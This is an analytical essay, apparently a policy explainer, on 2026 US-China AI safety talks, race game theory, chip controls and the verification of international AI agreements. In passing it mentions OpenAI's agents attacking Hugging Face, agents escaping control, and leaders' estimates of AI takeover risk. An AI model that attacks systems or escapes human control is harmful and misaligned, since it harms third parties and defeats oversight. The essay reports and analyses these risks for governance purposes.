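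The talks went ahead anyway on 20 September, when Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, during a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) took its headline from the contrast between the talks and Trump's public remarks. Bessent said afterwards that he hoped the two sides could reach a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said labs could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

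That is hard to reconcile with what Bessent had said twelve days earlier. If the labs can slow down whenever they like, China's unwillingness to pause can't be what prevents America from pausing. He may have meant that one company can take more care without the whole country stopping. But the labs' main complaint is that none of them can do this alone, and his answer doesn't solve that problem.

Trump and Xi then approved the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House text gave no opening date for the channel and no details on which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). The channel's usefulness would depend on these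 details. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so a channel that opened only once the cause was certain would have gone unused during that time.

The day after the summit, the two governments described it differently. China's foreign ministry spoke of a joint effort to discuss risks and benefits, and said it respected the American preference for the term "super intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, which is more than most estimates support, and said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

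The American position softened in November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest start on the second rung of Amodei's ladder, though sharing methods falls far short of requiring the tests.

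Bessent announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese readout mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments haven't said what counts as a major military action or how much a person would have to do. A commander could therefore claim to comply whether they approved each strike or only the whole operation.

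Trump went further the next day, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. Earlier that week he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain with Xi, which would also suit how he likes to negotiate. It is just as possible that nobody in the White House tried to reconcile them.

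The officials' exchange was supposed to follow, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month and argued that it should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, although both had quickly publicised the September talks. The officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the meeting until after Trump and Xi next meet, which diplomats expect to happen at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

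### A slowdown or second place

On 14 September, the day Trump made his remark about guardrails, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose lead was disappearing. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said China didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

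Both governments now suspect that a slowdown is a trick. Many in China think the Americans want one to preserve their lead, while Trump says "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China". Trump's suspicion fits a slowdown by American labs alone, which would let China catch up, while the Chinese suspicion fits a speed limit shared by both countries, which would keep China behind. For example, if American models were eight months of work ahead when the limit began and both sides then worked at half speed, Chinese labs would need sixteen months to reach the level the Americans had at the start. The Americans would still be eight months of work ahead when the limit ended.

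Amodei also wants tighter chip controls while the talks go on, which would leave Beijing worse off than the speed limit alone. To Beijing, this looks like an offer to stay second and fall further behind. Fudan University expects China to be willing to discuss safety but not to accept American chips on Washington's conditions, and calls chips the most practical test of whether either side is sincere.

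A cap on capability, like the thresholds OpenAI proposed in November, would be better for China than a limit on the speed of development. If every country's labs had to stop at the same level, Chinese labs could catch up while American labs waited. Beijing's reaction to a cap would therefore be better evidence of its attitude to slowing down than its reaction to Amodei's essay. The chance for China to catch up would also make a cap less attractive to Washington than a speed limit.

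Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many analysts took as a statement of China's conditions for the talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the post attacked Anthropic and said the Americans would have to separate a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition and show that any rules also bound their own companies, including through third-party audits. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which suggests that Beijing does not oppose all limits.

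The first condition is reasonable in principle but easy to abuse. Zilan Qian notes that people in China use "loss of control" in many senses, and either side could define a genuine threat so narrowly that nothing would qualify. Chinese negotiators could also use the distinction to raise chip controls at every meeting.

Washington may have gone further towards meeting the second condition than it realises. It has held back releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, while its testing scheme exempts Chinese open models, so American companies currently face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. Besides hiring external auditors, the companies that signed the White House accord aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA. But the accord is voluntary and the administration keeps its testing scheme secret, so a Chinese official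 who asked for proof that the rules work would find little evidence.

China's plans for global AI governance don't include a slowdown. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in Tsinghua CISS, presents this as treating AI as a public good, with a central role for the United Nations. She also wants the United States and China to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication. All of this would help China win friends and customers for its open models, and none of it would limit the size of the models DeepSeek trains. But some experts heard a hint in Xi's July speech that he might restrict open models if they became a security problem, which would be a real concession.

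Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is therefore a guess. His government hadn't proposed a pause to China, and Guo was responding to a debate among American companies. The guess may still be right, because China has never proposed a limit on the speed of development, and several of its leading companies want AGI. Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the US and China don't yet agree even on which models to test or what role governments should play.

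On this evidence, Beijing would probably accept a ban on helping terrorists make weapons, and might accept shared methods for testing models. It would almost certainly reject a speed limit that came with tighter chip controls. Its response to a common cap is the hardest to predict. Washington could learn something by asking privately, since even a refusal would provide evidence for Bessent's existing claims.

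## Whether a larger American lead helps or hinders a deal

A larger lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down, but it could also make China less willing to do the same. The stronger effect depends mostly on how much each government fears losing control of AI. A larger lead helps if both are very worried, but if they are only moderately worried, the country behind may treat the leader's caution as a chance to overtake.

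### Why a lead might bring China to the table

In its May paper, Anthropic says that America and its allies already compete from "a position of great strength" and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. People who talk about leverage can mean several different things:

- China might stop racing because it can't win.
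- Washington might have something to offer, such as chips, that China can get only by agreeing.
- Washington might do well enough without a deal to hold out for better terms.

Chip controls have to last if they are to persuade China that it can't win, but Washington has to be willing to lift them if it wants to use them as an offer in a deal. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during talks. But if signing wouldn't get China any chips, the controls give it no reason to sign. Congress may also make the controls harder to trade away, because a president can't easily lift one that is written into law. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects lawmakers to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

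A government that can hold out for better terms may also decide it doesn't need a deal. Trump's remarks after the September summit suggested he thought the United States didn't need one.

The Chinese may fear that negotiating from behind is a trap. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing, who was told that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Arms control didn't bring the Soviet Union down, but someone who links the two will be wary of any agreement that the stronger side proposes.

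### Why equals might find it easier

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Amodei called for tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that it was instead a reason to cooperate. They used the analogy of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should race, but two runners who start level should call the race off, because each has a real chance of being shot.

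They suggested replacing the race with a joint laboratory led by one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally, and both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, or each government would suspect the other of racing in secret.

The footrace analogy gives a reason to think a big lead would make Washington less interested in a deal, but it doesn't quite support the claim that China would refuse one from behind. The runner in front refuses to call off the race, while the one nine and a half miles back would be delighted to stop. China is reluctant for a different reason, which is that pacing would keep it in second place. A country far behind might accept a deal that shares the prize but reject one that only slows everybody down.

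Goldstein and Salib also argue that countries gain least from racing harder when they are nearly tied. If AI that is 5% better than a rival's brings a 5% advantage, but AI that is 10% better brings a 20% advantage, a small lead is worth little, and the rival can easily match it. This is reasonable if small leads bring small rewards. But if a country that is one month ahead when AI takes over AI research can stay ahead for good, extra effort does the most good when countries are nearly tied.

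Their worry about war is harder to dismiss. A country that expects its rival to leap ahead might start a war while it still has a chance of winning. Karl Mueller gives a similar warning in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a false belief that it could soon disarm them might provoke an attack. A lead big enough to make China give up racing could also frighten it into attacking.

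### Threatening to hold China back

By October 2026, the same two writers wanted Washington to be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions that would hold it back, to get a deal in which both countries slow down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

This takes something from each theory. The threat applies the sort of pressure Amodei wants from chip controls, while the deal is meant to bind both sides. But the threat can work only if China can escape the restrictions by agreeing to the deal. Washington has already imposed many of the chip controls it might threaten, so it would have to offer to relax some of them or threaten new ones.

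China would also have to believe the threat. GZERO Media notes that Trump started a trade war last year and backed down after China retaliated effectively, so Beijing has good reason to doubt a threat to cut trade in general. A threat limited to chips is more credible because the United States has much less to lose by carrying it out. But Beijing has refused to let in 600,000 American chips, which suggests that it won't give up everything to get them.

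### What a lead does in models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives some support to the idea that a lead improves safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. A winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

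The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 1, the leader takes precautions of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.8 cuts that chance to 20%, and halving the enmity has the same effect. Amodei could therefore cite the model to argue for a larger lead, and his critics could cite it to argue for making rivals less afraid of losing.

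The second team in the real race is another American lab, so in this model a bigger lead over China would make the leader more careful only if the American labs first agreed to act as one team. That is the purpose of Amodei's second step.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams may take greater risks when they know more about one another. If the capability gap between two bitter rivals can be as large as the gain from dropping every precaution, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither knows its own or the other's capability, and about 67% when both know both. The risk is higher because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. On this account, Washington and Beijing would do better to share information about accidents than about progress.

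The teams in that model can't make agreements. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closer to the present question by asking when two countries would each find it worthwhile to pause. This is the preprint that Sinha used against Amodei, and it has four parameters:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
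- **The cost of losing control, *C*,** is how bad a catastrophe would be for each country, compared with the value of winning safely. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty, *σ*,** reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

Each country either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% after looking at surveys of researchers. Depending on the parameters, the countries end up in one of four situations:

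- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it expected the other to, but otherwise both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- **Preemption:** both race.

If the leader has paused, the laggard will pause too when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1.

Here *s* is the safety of racing, which is 0.85. *B* is (1 − *s*) / *σ* and measures how much racing improves a country's odds against a rival that has paused. *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both countries behave alike. A wider gap raises *P*, so the laggard has to fear a worse catastrophe before it will pause, because a country far behind has little chance of winning if it pauses and most of its chance comes from racing.

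The leader, by contrast, gains less from racing as its position becomes safer. The table applies the preprint's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries behaved alike.

| Cost of losing control | Countries are level | One country has a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
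| 3 | Both pause if they trust each other | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In this model, a large lead prevents a deal when a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. When it is five times as bad, a large lead leads to a deal, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Sinha was right that the laggard's fear matters in this model, and that cutting its chip supply would not by itself make it pause. But if the laggard is frightened enough, a deal is easier to reach when the leader is far ahead than when the two are tied.

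The model also suggests two ways to get the laggard to pause when only the leader would otherwise do so. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the added risk reduces its net gain to only about 3% of the value of winning. A modest trade penalty could cancel that gain, which supports Goldstein and Salib's proposal. Alternatively, the leader could share the benefits. If second place were worth 30% of a win instead of nothing, the laggard would pause at a cost of 3 however far behind it was. Washington might therefore be able to keep its lead and still get an agreement.

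These thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, and nobody has peer-reviewed the preprint. In its model, each country also chooses only once, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. In reality, the loser could carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own, so a reckless laggard would be more dangerous than it is in the model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to pause is worthless unless it can be enforced. The main alternative model is the stag hunt, from a parable of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. A promise to hunt the stag is worth much more, because nobody wants to break it as long as everyone else keeps it.

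In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) think global competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They point out that one country's use of a model needn't stop another from using it. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model, for example. This is a good argument about trade and medicine, but it is much less convincing about war, because a military advantage exists only if the other side lacks it.

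A philosophy teacher makes a better case in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The argument depends on whether a country would want to cheat on a rival that had paused. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and a country that builds superintelligence has a probability *p* of losing control of it. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, while keeping the agreement is worth 0. When *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*), cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

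If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 50% before a deal can hold. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad losing the race would be, because a country that cheats while its rival is paused won't lose.

The risk of losing the race matters when a country doubts that its rival will pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In its example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It should therefore build, because building carries the lower risk. If an agreement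 brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, the United States should hold back.

RAND researchers have reached similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a game in which two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

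The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits governments that see a large prize and little danger, while the stag hunt fits those that see a large danger. But the simple versions of both games leave out the American lead because they treat the players as equals.

### A worked example with a leader and a follower

The numbers in this example are invented. The United States starts ahead. For either country, leading is worth +10, parity is worth 0 and trailing is worth −10. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each country's total. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both countries race, 15% if only one does and 5% if neither does. A country that races alone takes or keeps the lead.

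If both countries pace, there is a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong and the United States stays ahead. The expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for the United States and −14.5 for China. The rest of the table uses the same calculation.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States paces** | US 4.5, China −14.5 | US −23.5, China −6.5 |
| **The United States races** | US −6.5, China −23.5 | US −12, China −28 |

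China does better by breaking this agreement, since racing while the United States complies gives it −6.5, compared with −14.5 if both comply. Racing alone increases the risk of catastrophe but gives China a good chance of taking the lead. The United States has no incentive to break the agreement first, but if it expects China to race, it does better by racing too, which gives it −12 instead of −23.5.

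Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, no pair of choices here is stable. If the United States races, China does best to pace. But if China paces, the United States does best to pace too, which tempts China to race again.

China would be tempted to cheat only if it could get away with it. If the United States could detect the cheating early and start racing in time to keep its lead, China's payoff would be −28, which is worse than if it had kept the deal. The deal could then hold despite the American lead.

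Without such early detection, one remedy is chip controls strong enough to stop China from overtaking the United States. If China raced alone, it would take on the extra risk and still come second, for a payoff of −23.5, so it would do better to pace and accept −14.5. Whatever China did, the United States would also want to pace, so neither country would need to trust the other.

The other remedy is a deal that brings the two countries level. If both then paced, each would get −5, because parity is worth nothing and the 5% risk of catastrophe remains. A country that raced alone would get −6.5, so both would prefer to keep the agreement.

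Both remedies look worse if China sees no danger in AI:

| Arrangement | China paces | China races alone | China paces, seeing no danger | China races alone, seeing no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead, no effective controls | −14.5 | −6.5 | −10 | +10 |
| Controls that prevent overtaking | −14.5 | −23.5 | −10 | −10 |
| Deal that brings parity | −5 | −6.5 | 0 | +10 |

If China saw no danger, it would break the parity deal, because it could exchange a tie for a win at no apparent risk. Under controls, it would come second whether it raced or paced, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

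The parity deal fails well before China's fear reaches zero. China's margin for keeping it is only 1.5 points, and Beijing would cheat if it thought every risk was 15% smaller than these figures. Chip controls allow more room for error, because they hold China to the agreement as long as its chance of overtaking by racing alone is below about 53%. They can therefore leak considerably and still work. But if Beijing believed in only half the danger, that chance would have to be below about 24%. Fear and chip controls can thus partly substitute for each other.

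The two governments would prefer different remedies. Controls that work are worth 4.5 to the United States and −14.5 to China, while parity is worth −5 to each. Washington would have no good reason to offer parity if it could rely on the controls, and Beijing would have no good reason to accept permanent second place if it thought it could evade them. A compromise may be possible. If Washington kept its lead but shared enough of the benefits to make second place worth −1.5 to China instead of −10, China would do slightly better by keeping the agreement than by racing alone.

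### How likely is a loss of control?

None of the three leaders has given enough numbers to fill in such a table. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis says it is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible".

By that post's test, a mutual pause could hold at 10% if a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say human extinction easily meets this condition. But a commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may put a very high value on building it soon. Amodei, who expects great medical benefits from AI, might therefore put the ratio lower than someone who thinks of winning mainly as beating China.

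His estimate makes an agreement look possible. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, whether he should want controls first also depends on the Chinese estimate, and Beijing hasn't published one. If Chinese leaders are only moderately worried, a wider American lead could make them less willing to pause.

### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

American officials talk about AI as a winner-take-all race. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Sinha observes that these remarks correspond to the greatest possible winner's advantage in the Leuven model, which leaves the least room for a deal. Amodei was nearly as emphatic in January 2025, warning that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access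 to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*.

James Fearon, in the collection from Kreps and colleagues, thinks such fears are probably overstated. He argues that even a country with a huge advantage in AI couldn't safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. It couldn't test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off the internet. He worries more that AI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction. Amodei, by contrast, isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. If Fearon is right, coming second in AI would be bad but survivable, and both countries have less to gain by racing.

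In the worked example, if China races, the United States should race too, unless the risk of catastrophe when both race is more than about 30%. Above that, it would do better to pace and let China take the lead, assuming the risk stays at 15% when only one country races. If America lost 50 points from a Chinese lead instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 61%. If a Chinese lead were as bad as a catastrophe, the United States should race at any risk.

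Hardly anyone in this debate puts a number on how bad a Chinese lead would be, so people can easily misunderstand why they disagree. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether to race if one thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad as extinction and the other thinks it would be a tenth as bad.

### Do controls poison trust?

The parity deal turns the example into a stag hunt, so each country has to believe the other will keep its word. If both raced from a level start and stayed level, each would get −20, while a country that paced alone would get −23.5. Pacing is then worthwhile only if a country is at least 70% sure that the other will pace too. If the United States would lose 50 points from a Chinese lead, it would have to be about 96% sure. A government that strongly fears falling behind may therefore refuse a deal even if it would like both sides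 to keep it.

Chip controls could make a deal harder to reach if they fail to preserve a large American lead. A deal made with such a lead would require little trust on either side, but a deal between equals would require more, and the controls may have destroyed the trust it needs. Controls that work at first could lead to the same result, since China would have resented them for years and would have a strong reason to develop its own chips.

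Harsh language may cause some of the damage that people blame on the chip controls. On thezvi, Mowshowitz complained about Amodei's use of it. Washington could restrict chips while saying plainly that it wants China to prosper and would relax the restrictions as part of a deal, but so far it hasn't.

Events in November provided a small test. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for months to keep advanced American chips from China, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi and advisers who doubted the value of commercial warfare slowed him down. The rule on remote access came out just hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. GZERO Media thinks it was meant partly to calm public anger, but also to avoid antagonising China too much.

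Xi still met Trump three days later, so a significant new control didn't stop the two countries from talking. But Beijing gives up very little by talking, and neither government was asking the other to slow down. The months before the rule are a bigger problem for anyone who wants both controls and a deal, because Chinese companies kept using American chips through the loophole while Washington hesitated for the sake of good relations. The AI talks had also produced few tangible results, according to the L.A. Times.

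## Whether an agreement with China could be checked

In the worked example, China would keep a deal that left it in second place if the United States could catch any cheating early enough to protect its lead. Inspectors could probably catch violations of rules about large data centres that early, if each government let them in, but they couldn't yet do the same for a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

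### What inspectors would look for

Amodei's four levels of agreement ask for progressively more, but they don't get steadily harder to check.

The lowest level of agreement would be a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Each side would want to know that the other's models refuse to help. Government testers can check released models without anyone's permission, by buying access to closed ones and downloading open ones. They would also have to test whether users could remove an open model's safeguards. A government could cheat by keeping an unrestricted copy in a military laboratory. Running that copy would take only a few chips, so inspectors would probably never find it. But neither government wants to help terrorists, so the ban would be worth having even with poor checks.

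Compulsory testing before release needs more cooperation. A company could submit a weaker model and release a stronger one, or keep the stronger one for its own use. If the model is open-weight, testers can compare the file they tested with the one the company publishes. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), testing inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then confirm that the company serves customers the model that was tested. The researchers doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined government, and they warn that the science of testing is at an early stage, so a dangerous model could pass even if no one cheats.

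A speed limit on self-improvement is harder to check, because inspectors would have to know how much AI research each side's AI is doing. An evaluator inside a company could check Amodei's proposed waiting period by searching the company's records for signs that a new model had started work on its successor before the period ended. But nobody outside the company can see which model wrote a piece of code. A company could also describe ordinary research as safety research, or move the work to a site that inspectors don't know about.

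Amodei thinks a full pause would be especially hard to verify. The reward for a secret project would be greatest when everyone else had stopped. But a pause would simplify the inspectors' job in one way, because any large training run would break the rules, whereas under a speed limit they would have to judge whether a permitted run was going too fast. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they can have the power to those chips cut and check that it stays off.

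### Finding the chips

Inspectors would need to know that declared chips are doing what their owners say and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But inspectors would also need access to SMIC's factories in China, and TSMC's records can be misleading, as its accidental production of chips for Huawei showed. Export controls make counting easier by leaving fewer foreign chips in China to find, but they also make it harder because foreigners can't easily count the chips China makes instead.

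Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

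These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with as many as 100,000 H100s, though they think it would be difficult to conceal. Some researchers worry about undersea data centres. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated whether surveillance could find them.

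The importance of a hidden site depends on what the agreement prohibits. Draft agreements often limit the total number of calculations in a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on paper. If a hidden site managed 40% of that, it would reach the two limits in these times:

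| Size of the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to find sites that look like supermarkets. To enforce the higher one, they would mainly need to find very large sites, which are the easiest for satellites to detect. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a limit fixed at 10²⁷ would allow increasingly dangerous models every year. Governments would have to keep lowering it, which would make checking harder each time.

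### Telling what the chips are doing

A sensor next to a chip can distinguish training from answering questions, although the two look alike in a satellite photograph, as Sinha objects. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or serving a model. He then looked for current that didn't match these recordings. The method detected all 188 times he hid training among the permitted work, typically within three seconds.

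The test was much easier than policing a hostile government would be. Kimpson used one chip and a tiny model, and he didn't test an opponent who adapts to evade the detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When he mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm's threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

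False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips together, inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips and look for many at once. Somebody would still need to show that this works.

A speed limit would be even harder to check, because much automated AI research isn't training. An AI agent that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments does the same kind of computing as a chatbot that answers customers, so even a perfect detector of training would miss it. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, which could expose company secrets and customers' private conversations.

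Many useful experiments are also very small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which inspectors are more likely to detect.

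Scher and Thiergart think one of the more promising methods is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange enough data with the outside to answer users in text but not enough to join a large training run efficiently. This might limit secret training without revealing any code, but it wouldn't stop AI agents from doing research within each group.

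### What is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The researchers think that governments could use the first three with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

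| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Available now, if governments allow them | Takes many inspectors, who can't watch all the time |
| Satellites | Available now | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Depends on how loyal the staff are to the cheat |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, on a 2024 estimate | A government may tamper with them |
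| Re-running parts of recorded training runs | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Doctored code or data may pass |
| Power and current sensors | Laboratory tests | Corrupt recordings and false alarms |
| Security features in new chips | Needs more research | Owners may have to replace older chips |

The estimate of under two years is for a secure processor that sits beside a chip and can compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner has declared. Installing it around the world would take longer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a related device, which would record a data centre's network traffic. Scher and Thiergart say most of the tools they studied need years of research. They are more hopeful about inspections, which can often replace missing technology if governments allow enough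 access. The most demanding audits, with surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring, aren't feasible yet, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

These studies cover time in more detail than money. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the limit on computing power falls, because more people would be able to exceed it.

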